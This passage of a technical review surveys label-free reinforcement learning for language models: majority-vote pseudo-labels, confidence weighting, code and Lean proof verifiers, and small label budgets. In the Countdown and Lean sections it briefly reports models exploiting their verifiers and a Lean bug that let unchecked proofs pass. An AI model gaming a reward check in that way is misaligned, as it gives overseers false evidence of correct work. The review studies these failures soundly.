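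SCRL also preserved more of the rarer correct solutions than plain voting did. After training on AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-3B had a pass@16 on AMC of 60.2% with SCRL and 54.2% with plain voting, both down from 67.5% before training.

### Weighing the reasoning as well as the count

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) presents SCOPE, a method that gives more confident rollouts a bigger vote. It measures confidence at each token by how concentrated the probability is on a single candidate, averages this over each reasoning step, and then averages the steps. In the eight-rollout example, the three rollouts ending in 24 outvote the four ending in 18 if their average confidence is more than a third higher.

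SCOPE also divides the rollouts into subgroups and gives each its own pseudo-label, chosen by a weighted vote over a random resample of all the rollouts. When the vote is close, different subgroups can get different labels, so an answer that narrowly loses overall can still earn some reward. SCOPE chooses the subgroup size by balancing agreement with the labels against the variety of labels.

Averaged over four maths benchmarks, SCOPE beat plain voting by 4.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 2.1 for Qwen3-1.7B, 1.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4.0 for Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500, however, the Llama model did 1.3 points worse with SCOPE than with plain voting.

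In CoRE, Mehrish and Vascon combine the model's confidence with the similarity of its reasoning across rollouts. They link every pair of rollouts that share a final answer, and the link is stronger if the solutions use similar wording and the model was confident in both. All rollouts start with equal weight, and an iterative procedure shifts weight towards those whose links are strongest in total. The answer with the most weight at the end becomes the pseudo-label.

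Suppose n rollouts give the correct answer and a larger number, m, share a wrong one. If confidence is equal, the correct answer wins only if

c_correct > c_wrong · (m − 1)/(n − 1)

where c is the strength of the ties within each group. With three correct rollouts against four wrong ones, the correct group's ties must be more than 1.5 times as strong. With eight against 24, they must be about 3.3 times as strong. Similarity alone can't achieve that, because CoRE's similarity score for two texts ranges only from 0.5 to 1.

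A correct minority can still win the vote if it is confident enough, because the required ratio of correct to wrong rollouts shrinks exponentially as the correct ones become more confident than the wrong ones. By the same formula, a confident wrong minority can overturn a correct majority.

Mehrish and Vascon tested seven models across 42 model–benchmark pairs, with three random seeds each. On average, CoRE scored 21.7 points higher than the untrained models and plain voting scored 20.4 points higher, so the richer consensus added 1.3 points. CoRE's largest gain over plain voting was 7.5 points. Using only the ties or only the confidence scores worked about as well as plain voting.

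CoRE also reduces the influence of problems on which the rollouts have little in common. It scales each problem's contribution to the update after GRPO has computed the advantages, because GRPO's normalization would cancel the scaling if it were applied to the rewards.

Wu, Tan and colleagues describe another approach, SR-TTRL, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, a separate paper with the same main title. The model summarizes one solution for each distinct answer, compares the summaries and picks the most plausible answer as the pseudo-label. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, SR-TTRL beat plain voting by 9.1 points. The same model produces and judges the answers, so a misconception that causes a wrong answer can also make it look plausible.

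### Keeping solutions varied

EVOL-RL (Zhou et al., 2025) keeps the answer that wins the vote and adds a novelty reward for reasoning that differs in content from the other rollouts. This counteracts the tendency of training on votes to make solutions alike. The novelty reward can also differ between rollouts when they all reach the same answer, so those problems can still affect the policy.

In the SCOPE paper's comparison on Qwen3-8B, EVOL-RL averaged 58.22% over the four maths benchmarks and plain voting averaged 58.21%. EVOL-RL did about 6 points worse on AIME 2024 and 1 to 3 points better on the other three. These are single-attempt scores, so they don't measure the variety that EVOL-RL aims to preserve. Rewarding novelty also can't correct a wrong pseudo-label, because if the vote wrongly picks 18, the policy can learn several ways of reaching 18.

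### Asking a model from another family

All these methods take their votes or scores from the policy or a copy of it. A model from another family, with different training data, may make different mistakes. Using such a model is a borderline case, because the evidence comes from outside the policy but is only another model's output.

Suppose two models each give a wrong majority answer on 35% of problems. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 12% of problems, and their answers would often differ on those. If they shared most of their errors, both would be wrong on close to 35%. The benefit of adding a second model therefore depends on how much their errors overlap, which developers can't measure without some known answers.

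One possible score is cross-model entropy, the second model's uncertainty at each token of the policy's solution. This entropy can be low even when the models disagree, for example when the policy writes 18 where the second model gives nearly all its probability to 24. The probability that the second model gives to the written token would reveal the disagreement.

The harmonic mean offers another way to use a second model, since its formula allows the two sets of votes to come from different models instead of different wordings. If the second model is stronger than the policy, though, much of any improvement may come from copying that model's knowledge.

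### The repairs under equal conditions

Most of the gains above come from papers that introduce the method in question, and they shrink or disappear in other researchers' tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, trained four models on DAPO-14k with 32 rollouts per problem for every method. These are average scores over eight benchmarks in maths, science, general knowledge and coding:

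| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 18.4% | 27.0% | 34.5% | 23.5% |
| Self-Harmony | 18.5% | 27.4% | 35.2% | 21.5% |
| Co-rewarding | 18.4% | 27.1% | 34.9% | 24.2% |
| SCOPE | 15.1% | 26.6% | 33.7% | 21.8% |
| SR-TTRL | 18.7% | 26.7% | 34.6% | 23.9% |
| GMAE with plain votes | 20.4% | 28.9% | 37.1% | 25.2% |
| True answers | 22.0% | 34.1% | 40.9% | 27.4% |

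The four existing repairs beat plain voting by at most 0.7 points, and SCOPE did worse than plain voting on every model. The setting may partly explain these results, since Self-Harmony and SR-TTRL were designed for test-time training. Wang, Liu and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, because GMAE is their own method.

GMAE reduces the effect of chance in a small vote. A rollout whose answer is 24 may be rewarded in one group of 16 but not in another, depending on the other 15 answers. For each rollout, GMAE forms up to 10,000 alternative groups from the 32 samples, holds a vote in each and uses the results to estimate the rollout's average advantage. A correct answer that would win some of the votes therefore keeps some of its reward. If a wrong answer would win nearly all of them, averaging makes no difference.

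### Mistakes that survive every comparison

Suppose a policy has learned a wrong rule. However the question is worded, it gives the resulting wrong answer in 60% of its rollouts and the correct one in 30%. It is equally confident in both. The harmonic means across wordings are therefore 0.6 and 0.3, and SCRL accepts the wrong answer because it has enough votes and a large lead. Confidence weighting doesn't change the result, and neither does checking it with a second model that has learned the same wrong rule.

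A second problem could have the same percentages and confidence scores, but with the 60% answer correct. Any rule that overturned the vote on the first problem would also overturn it on the second. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about plain votes, and the same reasoning applies to rewordings, confidence scores and other models' outputs.

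These methods can still help on average if correct answers tend to be more stable than wrong ones, or if models tend to give them with more confidence. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that models were much more likely to repeat a correct answer than a wrong one when the question was reworded. But measuring that tendency requires an answer key, and the tendency may change as the policy trains.

### Delaying collapse and preventing it

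Long training on a large problem set is the harder test, because plain voting collapses there. *Co-rewarding* gives an example of this collapse, in which Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on votes, correctly worked out that the answer to a problem was 142 and then gave 0 as its final answer.

Co-rewarding-I remained stable on the 7,500 competition problems but collapsed on DAPO-14k. Co-rewarding-II remained stable on both. Its training curves on DAPO-14k cover about 300 steps of 128 problems, or just under three passes through the data. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained for a single pass, or 211 steps of 64 problems. In their runs, GMAE improved steadily, while several other methods rose and then fell sharply. The scores in their table don't reflect these declines, because they chose each method's best checkpoint using 500 problems with known answers.

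The evidence for the other methods comes from small problem sets. *Self-Harmony* reports no training failures, but each run used a single benchmark, and the published label-accuracy curves cover only about 100 steps. He et al. found that even plain voting can be stable on a small enough set. The evidence for SCRL is somewhat better, because it stayed stable for ten passes through Minerva while plain voting with Qwen2.5-Math-7B peaked at 14.5% and then declined. CoRE reached plain voting's final accuracy in 54–70% fewer steps, which is evidence of faster learning but not of longer stability.

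Co-rewarding-II and GMAE therefore have the best evidence for delaying collapse on a large problem set, but neither has been shown to prevent it. In experiments by He and colleagues, the most stable settings for intrinsic rewards lasted about 1,000 steps before the policy collapsed. Co-rewarding-II's teacher also keeps moving towards the policy, so if the policy drifts for long enough, the labels will drift too.

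## Checking answers by running code and logic solvers

Running a program can expose a wrong answer that a policy gives however a question is worded, which can't be told apart from a correct one using the policy's outputs alone. Suppose most rollouts give 48 as the number of whole numbers from 1 to 999 that have a certain property. A few lines of Python can test all 999 and print the true count, regardless of how many rollouts agreed on 48. But a model usually has to write the program, and it can get that wrong too.

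### When checking is easier than solving

Checks are useful when judging an answer is easier than producing it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this difference as the *generation–verification gap*, which is how much a model's average score rises when a verifier's ratings reweight its outputs. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects,

gap = (accuracy of accepted outputs) − (accuracy of all outputs)

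If a is the share of correct outputs on a problem and q is the share that the verifier accepts, this works out as

gap = a(1 − a) · J / q

where J is Youden's J for the verifier. The gap is positive only if J is positive, and it is zero on a problem where every output is wrong.

The gap exists largely because search can require a lot of computation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one, but this may take a very long time. For example, filling in a Sudoku grid requires search, while checking a full grid only requires looking at each row, column and block.

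A language model can't always improve its accuracy by checking its own answers. On 4-by-4 Sudokus, Song and colleagues found no useful gain from self-checking for Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but about 26% of the solutions it kept after checking were correct. On trivia questions the gain stayed below one percentage point at every size, presumably because recognizing the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. On grade-school maths, medium and large models did gain from self-checking, but the gain shrank almost to zero after two or three rounds of training on their own filtered answers.

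The trivia result doesn't hold for all facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it, and more training closed the gap in most cases. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. An agent that keeps learning and judges its own answers could therefore reward outdated ones.

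Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine tasks and found that models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from using a verifier from another model family. Strong models were more likely to accept a wrong solution if they or a closely related model had produced it. Verification helped most on mathematical and logical tasks.

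For test-time training, the gap also varies with how much the rollouts agree. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-checking chose better pseudo-labels than voting when agreement was low, with a largest gain of more than 5 points, but made almost no difference when agreement was medium or high. The method therefore uses the model's own verdict to choose the label only when agreement is low. When agreement is high, it keeps the majority answer and also uses it to train the model as a verifier, so a large majority for a wrong answer could teach the verifier the same mistake.

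### Giving verified rollouts more votes

Liao and colleagues add a program to the vote. Their method, T3RL, keeps TTRL's sampling, rewards and updates, and changes only how the pseudo-label is chosen:

1. Give the problem and each rollout to a language model acting as verifier, which writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. Its instructions say not to assume that the rollout is correct, but it may borrow the rollout's method.
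2. Run the program in an interpreter.
3. Mark the rollout as verified if the program's output matches its final answer.
4. Give each verified rollout ω votes and every other rollout one vote. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.

In symbols, with v_i equal to 1 for a verified rollout and 0 otherwise,

ŷ = argmax_a Σ_i [1 + (ω − 1)·v_i] · 1[a_i = a]

where a_i is the final answer of rollout i. Setting ω to 1 gives the plain vote. The check affects training only when it changes the winning answer, since a verified rollout with a losing answer still gets no reward.

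Suppose 20 rollouts give the correct answer and 30 share one wrong answer. The plain vote goes to the wrong answer, 30 to 20. Now suppose that 50% of the correct rollouts and 15% of the wrong ones pass the check, and that ω is 5:

| Answer | Rollouts | Verified, on average | Votes from verified rollouts | Votes from the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
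| Wrong | 30 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 48 |

The correct answer leads by 60 votes to 48 on average. When it wins, all 20 correct rollouts get a reward and the 30 wrong ones get nothing. If each rollout passes or fails independently, the correct answer wins about 84% of the time, and more rollouts would raise that rate.

But the 30 wrong rollouts may well contain the same mistake, and the verifier can copy their method. If its programs repeat the mistake, all 30 rollouts can pass, and the wrong answer then wins by 150 votes to 60.

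Suppose this happens on 15% of such problems, and on the others no wrong rollout passes. The average pass rate for wrong rollouts is still 15%, and the correct answer still wins about 85% of the time. But the losses are now concentrated on particular problems, where sampling more rollouts doesn't help and the policy may train on the same wrong answer every time it returns to them. A developer can't tell from the average pass rate whether losses are concentrated this way or spread across problems.

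### What the checks changed

T3RL beat TTRL by an average of 2.3 points and won all 15 comparisons, with five models of 1 to 4 billion parameters each tested on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. Many differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but a method with no real advantage would be very unlikely to win every time. The largest gain was on AIME, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% with T3RL and 15.8% with TTRL, a difference of one or two problems out of 30.

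Verification changed the winning answer on only 5.4% of AIME problems, 10.75% of AMC problems and 12.87% of MATH-500 problems. This model's most common answer is wrong on about four fifths of AIME problems, so the checks must have left most of those wrong answers in place. On MATH-500, verification changed the winning answer more than twice as often as on AIME, but the gain was only 1.6 points, so some of the changes probably replaced one wrong answer with another, or a correct answer with a wrong one.

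Liao and colleagues also applied the weighted vote to 16 samples from the untrained model, which allows a comparison with the trained policies:

| Benchmark | Plain vote, untrained | Checked vote, untrained | Single attempt after TTRL | Single attempt after T3RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.2% | 20.8% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| AMC | 49.4% | 51.5% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| MATH-500 | 65.0% | 65.5% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

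On AIME and AMC, the policy trained with T3RL does about as well in one attempt as the untrained model does with a checked vote. Sharpening would produce this result, since a better vote gives the policy better answers to sharpen towards. The policy scores well above the checked vote only on MATH-500.

The trained policy needs much less computation to use, because it answers once without a verifier. Checks can also save computation in training. With 16 rollouts per problem, T3RL reached 20.0% on AIME using 60% fewer tokens, including the verifier's, than TTRL with 64 rollouts. But when both used 64 rollouts, T3RL used 61% more tokens than TTRL.

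Performance also depends on where the interpreter enters the process. In another test, Liao and colleagues let the policy run code while solving problems and took a plain vote on the results. This did worse than TTRL without tools. They suggest that tool-use errors mixed with reasoning errors, and that voting then reinforced both.

### Logic puzzles

Liao and colleagues found a much larger effect on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The verifier translated each puzzle into logical constraints for Z3, a program that checks whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies them all.

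In one puzzle, A says B is a knave, and B says they are different types. If true stands for a knight, A's statement becomes A = not B, and B's becomes B = (A differs from B). The only solution is that A is a knave and B is a knight.

The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 52.1% of the puzzles. Plain voting lowered this to 48.6%, while T3RL raised it to 78.5%.

A logic solver is a stronger check here than a Python program is on a competition problem. With two characters there are only four possible answers, and Z3 can rule out every wrong one once the translation is right, which makes the check almost as good as an answer key. The 26-point gain is therefore good evidence for exact checks, but it doesn't show how well T3RL would do on problems where the translation is the hard part.

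### Why an unreliable check still helped

Only 25% to 39% of the rollouts that the Python verifier approved were correct, depending on the policy. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this precision was 25%, and the verifier approved 51.5% of the correct rollouts. Its overall accuracy was 73.2%. These numbers imply that about 13% of all rollouts were correct and that about 24% of the wrong ones passed.

Precision was low mainly because wrong rollouts were so common. Passing the check still raised a rollout's chance of being correct from 13% to 25%, and J was about 0.28. In a weighted vote with ω at 5, a correct rollout counts for 3.06 votes on average and a wrong one for 1.94. With these weights, the example with 20 correct and 30 wrong rollouts becomes much closer, but the correct answer still wins by about 61 votes to 58. When the wrong rollouts give many different answers, their extra votes are split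 among those answers and rarely decide the result.

A filter uses the same verdicts but counts only verified rollouts, whereas a limited weight still lets a large unverified majority win. Suppose 20 rollouts agree on the correct answer, but the verifier can't turn their method into a working program, and one rollout with a wrong answer passes. The filter would choose the wrong answer by one vote to none, while a weighted vote with ω = 5 would keep the correct answer by 20 votes to 5.

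The results agree with this reasoning. Liao and colleagues got similar gains with ω at 2, 5 and 10, while filtering was less reliable.

If the verifier is too weak, even a weighted vote gives worse results. Training a policy of 0.5 billion parameters with a verifier of the same size gave an average score of 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for TTRL. The verifier often copied the rollout's answer into a program that only printed it, and at other times wrote code that wouldn't run. If it had copied every answer, every rollout would have received five votes and the winner would have stayed the same. Because it copied some answers and failed on others, some rollouts received extra votes for reasons unrelated to correctness.

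### How much the second model contributed

In the main experiments, the verifier was a separate model trained for programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Some of the gain could therefore have come from its abilities and not from checking as such. Liao and colleagues tested this by having each policy verify its own rollouts, with these results on AIME 2024:

| Policy | TTRL | T3RL, policy as verifier | T3RL, separate verifier |
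|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% | 39.8% | 40.0% |

They conclude that the gain comes from verification itself, not from another model's mathematical knowledge. The Llama and Qwen3 results support this, since self-checking achieved nearly all of the gain. But for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model with the largest gain, self-checking added only 0.9 of the 5.0 points. A 0.9-point difference is about a quarter of a problem on AIME and well within the variation between runs.

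The separate verifier scored only 1.7% on AIME, so its own mathematical reasoning can't have supplied many correct answers. It may have supplied programming skill that the maths model lacked. That is still outside help, and a maths model like this would improve much less if it had to check its own answers.

Running the code explains only part of the gain. When the same coding model judged rollouts without an interpreter, the AIME score was 18.3%, halfway between TTRL and the full method. With a larger 7-billion-parameter verifier, the scores were 20.0% without the interpreter and 21.7% with it.

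### Programs that come with tests

The solution to a programming problem is already a program, so the verifier needs to supply tests. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write both the program and the tests. The model runs the program on the tests and uses the results to revise the program, repeating this cycle until the tests pass or it runs out of turns.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained with ReVeal scored 36.9% on LiveCodeBench after the first turn, 39.5% after the third and 42.4% after the nineteenth, although training had allowed only three turns. Ordinary reinforcement learning without tools brought the same starting model to 36.5%, so nearly all of ReVeal's advantage came from testing and revising rather than from better first attempts. The published version of *ReVeal* (2026) reports continued improvement over more than 20 turns.

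The training used labeled data, although the abstracts present it as self-evolution. Each of the 11,151 training problems came with known solutions and trusted tests. The main reward was the share of trusted tests that the model's program passed. The model also earned a reward for the share of its own tests that a known correct solution passed, and training discarded tests that failed this check so they wouldn't mislead the model. Under these rewards, the accuracy of the model's tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The model had to rely on its own tests without a known solution to validate them only after training.

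ReVeal shows that a model can learn from trusted examples to test its own code well, but not that this skill would develop, or stay reliable, if the model's own tests set the reward.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried that harder version in *ZeroCoder*. A single model writes several programs and several tests for each problem, and an interpreter runs every program on every test. A selection rule then makes agreement usable for code by looking for a group of programs and tests that agree and rewarding the programs in that group.

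A test that accepts everything would agree with any program, so Fan and colleagues reward tests that reject slightly damaged copies of a selected program. Without trusted labels, their method improved Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's code generation by up to 14.5% relative to its starting score. They found that a fixed selection rule became less reliable as the model changed, and that recalibrating it with ten labelled problems raised the gain to 21.6%.

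Running a program shows accurately what it does, but the program still depends on the model's interpretation of the problem. If the model interprets "at most ten" as "fewer than ten", its programs and tests can contain the same error, so the wrong programs pass, as happened with the 30 wrong rollouts in the weighted vote.

### A model that judges its own arithmetic

In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 79 from 25, 3 and 4 (25 × 3 + 4). A solution can take many attempts to find but only a little arithmetic to check. He and colleagues used 4,000 of these puzzles to test *self-verification*, in which a model proposes an expression and then answers a second prompt asking whether the expression is valid.

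The description by He and colleagues leaves some doubt about where the reward came from. When discussing how rewards were computed, it mentions a ground-truth scoring function, a program that evaluates the expression exactly. If that program had set the reward in the self-verification runs, the experiment would have been ordinary training with verifiable rewards. This is unlikely, because they call the model's own verdict the "proxy reward used during training" and report that it often disagreed with the true reward. The program seems to have set the reward only in a comparison run, and otherwise it seems to have been used to track training progress.

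On that reading, the reward came from the model's judgement, and no program checked the answers during training. He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward because it relies on checking an answer being easier than solving the problem, but it is intrinsic under the definition based on where the evidence comes from. They argue that an external verifier stays equally reliable as the policy improves. That argument applies to the scoring program, but not to verdicts from a model whose weights are changing.

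Self-verification still worked much better than rewarding the average log-probability of the tokens. For both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy on separate puzzles was higher, and the true reward kept rising during training. Reward accuracy fell at around step 200, then recovered and settled above 50%. He et al. interpret the fall as an attempt to exploit the verifier and the recovery as evidence of real learning.

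The rising true reward is good evidence that the policy learned to solve the puzzles, but the recovery in reward accuracy is weaker evidence that the verifier resisted exploitation. If a verifier approved every expression, its accuracy would equal the policy's share of correct solutions and rise as the policy improved. Such a verifier couldn't have driven the improvement by itself, because GRPO learns nothing from identical rewards. However, a verifier could drift towards approving everything while its accuracy appeared to recover. Separate false-positive and false-negative rates would show whether this happened.

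The result also depended on which of two verification prompts He and colleagues used. They adapted one from *RLSR* (2025), an earlier method in which a language model judged its own answers to Countdown puzzles and integration problems. In the other, they told the model not to look for a solution itself and to reject empty or malformed expressions immediately. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned successfully only with the second prompt. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

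## Proof checkers and small numbers of trusted labels

A check that the policy or a small helper model writes can repeat the policy's mistakes. Trusted evidence from outside avoids this but takes more resources to obtain, so it is useful to know how little is enough. Egashira and colleagues had to use a correct verifier on every second step to prevent their worst collapse. Two studies from 2026 tried other ways to use limited trusted evidence. One obtained true answers for a fifth of the problems, and the other rewarded a majority answer only after a formal proof. Gupta and Joshi cite both as evidence that a little external verification recovers most of the benefit of true answers.

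### Which wrong votes do the damage

*When Self-Belief Misleads* first tests whether wrong pseudo-labels cause collapse. When the researchers trained models on pseudo-labels chosen by vote, label accuracy fell steadily and then performance dropped sharply. When they repeated the training but used an answer key to remove every problem with a wrong vote, performance stayed stable.

They measure how harmful a wrong vote is by the *corrective advantage gap* (CAG), the distance between the advantages GRPO computes from the true answer and those it computes from the vote:

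CAG = ‖A_gold − A_vote‖

In the earlier example, four of the eight rollouts end in 18, three in 24 (the correct answer) and one in 30. The gap is 5.33, close to the maximum of 5.66 for eight rollouts.

When the vote is right, the gap is zero. When the vote is wrong and no rollout is correct, the gap is 2.83, because the true answer would give every rollout a reward of 0 and so provide no learning signal. When the vote is wrong but at least one rollout is correct, the gap is above 4. The measure therefore favours problems where the policy sometimes produces the correct answer but the vote selects a wrong one.

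The study also proves that a larger gap lowers the best possible alignment between the two updates for a problem. If the rollouts' gradients are equally long and equally similar to one another, the cosine is exactly

cos = 1 − CAG²/(2G)

where G is the number of rollouts. In the example this is −0.77, so the vote pushes the policy in nearly the opposite direction from the true answer. The bound gets weaker as the gradients become less uniform. It also treats each problem separately, so it can't show whether errors on different problems cancel, as Wilson and colleagues found early in training, or add up.

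### Choosing what to label

Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so a developer can't use it directly to decide which answers to buy. A method called CARE predicts it instead:

1. Sample eight rollouts per problem and record the spread of answers, the lengths of the solutions and some of the model's internal activations.
2. Use a small classifier to estimate the probability that each majority answer is right. Keep the most reliable votes and multiply their advantages by this probability.
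3. For the other problems, use a second classifier to estimate how many of the rollouts outside the majority are correct. Together with the size of the majority, this gives an expected CAG.
4. Buy true answers for the problems with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of the batch.
5. Drop the remaining problems, update the policy, and train both classifiers on the new labels.

One weakness is that the labels come only from problems whose votes the first classifier marked as unreliable, so they can't be used to catch wrong votes that it marked as reliable.

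The researchers trained four models on DAPO-17k and, separately, on Knights and Knaves logic puzzles. The maths scores are averages over six benchmarks:

| Model and task | Votes only | Votes plus 20% random labels | CARE with 20% labels | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
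| Phi-4-mini, maths | 26.3% | 26.2% | 30.1% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, logic | 3.6% | 6.4% | 21.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 26.3% | 29.6% | 85.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 9.4% | 10.5% | 91.0% | 92.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, logic | 24.4% | 22.9% | 40.0% | 41.3% |

CARE finished within two points of full labelling in six of the eight comparisons. In the other two, both with Qwen3-4B, it finished four to five points behind. Random labels barely improved on plain voting, and the runs that used them still collapsed on maths.

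CARE and the random runs differed in more than their choice of labels. The random runs kept training on votes for the other 80% of problems, while CARE kept votes for only 10–25% of the maths problems and dropped the rest. Dropping the unlabelled problems improved the random runs too. When the researchers chose labels by the true CAG but kept all the other votes, Qwen3-1.7B scored 22.8%, slightly below plain voting. Much of CARE's advantage must therefore come from discarding doubtful votes, which requires no extra labels. Targeting still helped, because accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the second classifier with a random choice.

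The 20% budget applies to each batch, so over two passes through the data the labels could cover from 20% to 40% of the problems, depending on how often CARE chose the same ones twice. For Qwen3-1.7B, a 40% budget was enough to match full labelling.

### Rewarding only proved answers

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, replace the human label with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. The policy produces eight rollouts, and their majority answer becomes the only candidate for checking. Three models, each with 32 billion parameters, then handle the proof:

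- The first translates the question and the candidate answer into a Lean statement, with up to eight attempts.
- The second compares the translations with the original question and selects one.
- The third tries up to 16 times to write a proof that Lean accepts.

If a proof succeeds, the rollouts with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the answer may be wrong, the translation may have failed, or the third model may have missed a proof that exists.

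Chen and colleagues handle these cases with a fallback reward. Let α be the majority's share of the rollouts. For each rollout outside the majority, let z be the share of the other such rollouts that give the same answer, and let z̄ be the average of z. The rewards are

majority: r = −cα + cα²

others: r = α(z − z̄) + cα²

with c set to 0.01. In the example with 18, 24 and 30, this gives −0.0025 to each 18, about +0.086 to each 24 and −0.2475 to the 30. After GRPO's normalization, the advantages are −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42.

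The fallback therefore mostly promotes the runner-up, which is correct here. If the four rollouts outside the majority all gave different answers, only the tiny c terms would remain, and GRPO would scale them up to −1 for the majority and +1 for the rest. This would push the policy away from the majority answer even when that answer is correct but unproved.

### How close the proofs came to true answers

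Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 competition problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks in maths, coding, instruction following and general knowledge:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 23.95% | 28.01% | 29.48% |
| Plain voting | 32.64% | 30.92% | 41.42% |
| Answers from a 72-billion-parameter model | 35.13% | 32.00% | 41.82% |
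| Proofs, with no reward when the proof fails | 33.48% | 30.63% | 43.23% |
| Proofs with the fallback (JURY-RL) | 35.40% | 31.85% | 43.90% |
| True answers | 35.56% | 31.53% | 43.90% |

Without using any human labels, JURY-RL nearly matched training on true answers on average for all three models. But with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored about four points lower than training on true answers on each of two AIME exams and five points higher on general knowledge. JURY-RL's 32-billion-parameter helper models are also much larger than the policies being trained. Using a 72-billion-parameter model's answers as labels worked about as well on the two smaller policies, so JURY-RL's results can't be credited entirely to the proofs.

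One comparison suggests that small differences in the table mean little. Chen and colleagues tested a version that rewards the majority answer when no proof succeeds. By their formulas this is the same as plain voting, because the majority answer gets a reward of 1 whether or not a proof succeeds. Yet it averaged 28.26% on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 4.4 points below the plain voting run, and 34.16% on Qwen2.5-7B, 7.3 points below. Chance or some difference in the set-up must explain these gaps. Both are far larger than the 0.16-point gap between JURY-RL and training with true answers on the smallest model.

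The external evidence was not especially sparse either, as the share of majority answers with a proof rose from 53.0% to 70.7% in one run with Qwen2.5-7B. Checking the second and third most common answers as well made almost no difference, because most problems with a wrong majority answer had no correct rollout.

### What a proof checker guarantees

The Lean kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the given formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original question.

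*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) shows how much this can matter with a question about two sets of numbers. M contains the values of a² + 1, and N contains the values of b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is {2, 5, 10, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so the correct answer is that M is contained in N.

The Lean version uses natural numbers, and in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. For b = 2, b² − 4b + 5 equals 5 instead of 1. N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which no longer contains all of M. The correct answer can no longer be proved, but the opposite answer, that N is contained in M, can. A reward based on this translation would reject the right answer and could accept a wrong one.

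Other translations leave out part of the question. One version of a 1983 Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality but omits the question of when the two sides are equal. Another faulty statement required a sequence to have no period shorter than a given length, but the wording counted zero as a period. Every sequence has a period of zero, so no sequence could satisfy the condition, and the theorem was vacuously true and easy to prove.

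Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. They found 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them mechanically. Many of the versions overlap, so these counts are not an error rate.

The faults can make scores too low or too high. Two theorem-proving models solved none of 20 problems with proven faults, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered pass rates.

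Software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 made some proofs appear successful although the kernel had never checked them. At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's supposed proofs depended on the bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that models trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any such loophole that raises their reward.

### Translation errors in training

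JURY-RL's measurements show the same weakness. Its pipeline accepted 88.0% of the correct majority answers, but 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute these wrong acceptances mainly to translation into Lean. On MATH-500, the first model produced a valid Lean statement for 95.4% of problems, but on AIME 2025 it did so for only 66.7%. Some of the translations that the second model approved did not match the question: about one in eight on MATH-500 and nearly one in five on two other test sets.

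The pipeline also seems to accept a larger share of wrong majority answers as training proceeds. In the Qwen2.5-7B run, the share of correct majority answers rose from 50.9% to 67.9% but stayed below the share with a proof. If the pipeline kept accepting 88% of correct answers, it accepted about 17% of wrong majority answers at the start and 34% at the end, and Youden's J would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.54. This would make sense, because training tends to correct the wrong answers that the pipeline rejects and reinforce those it accepts.

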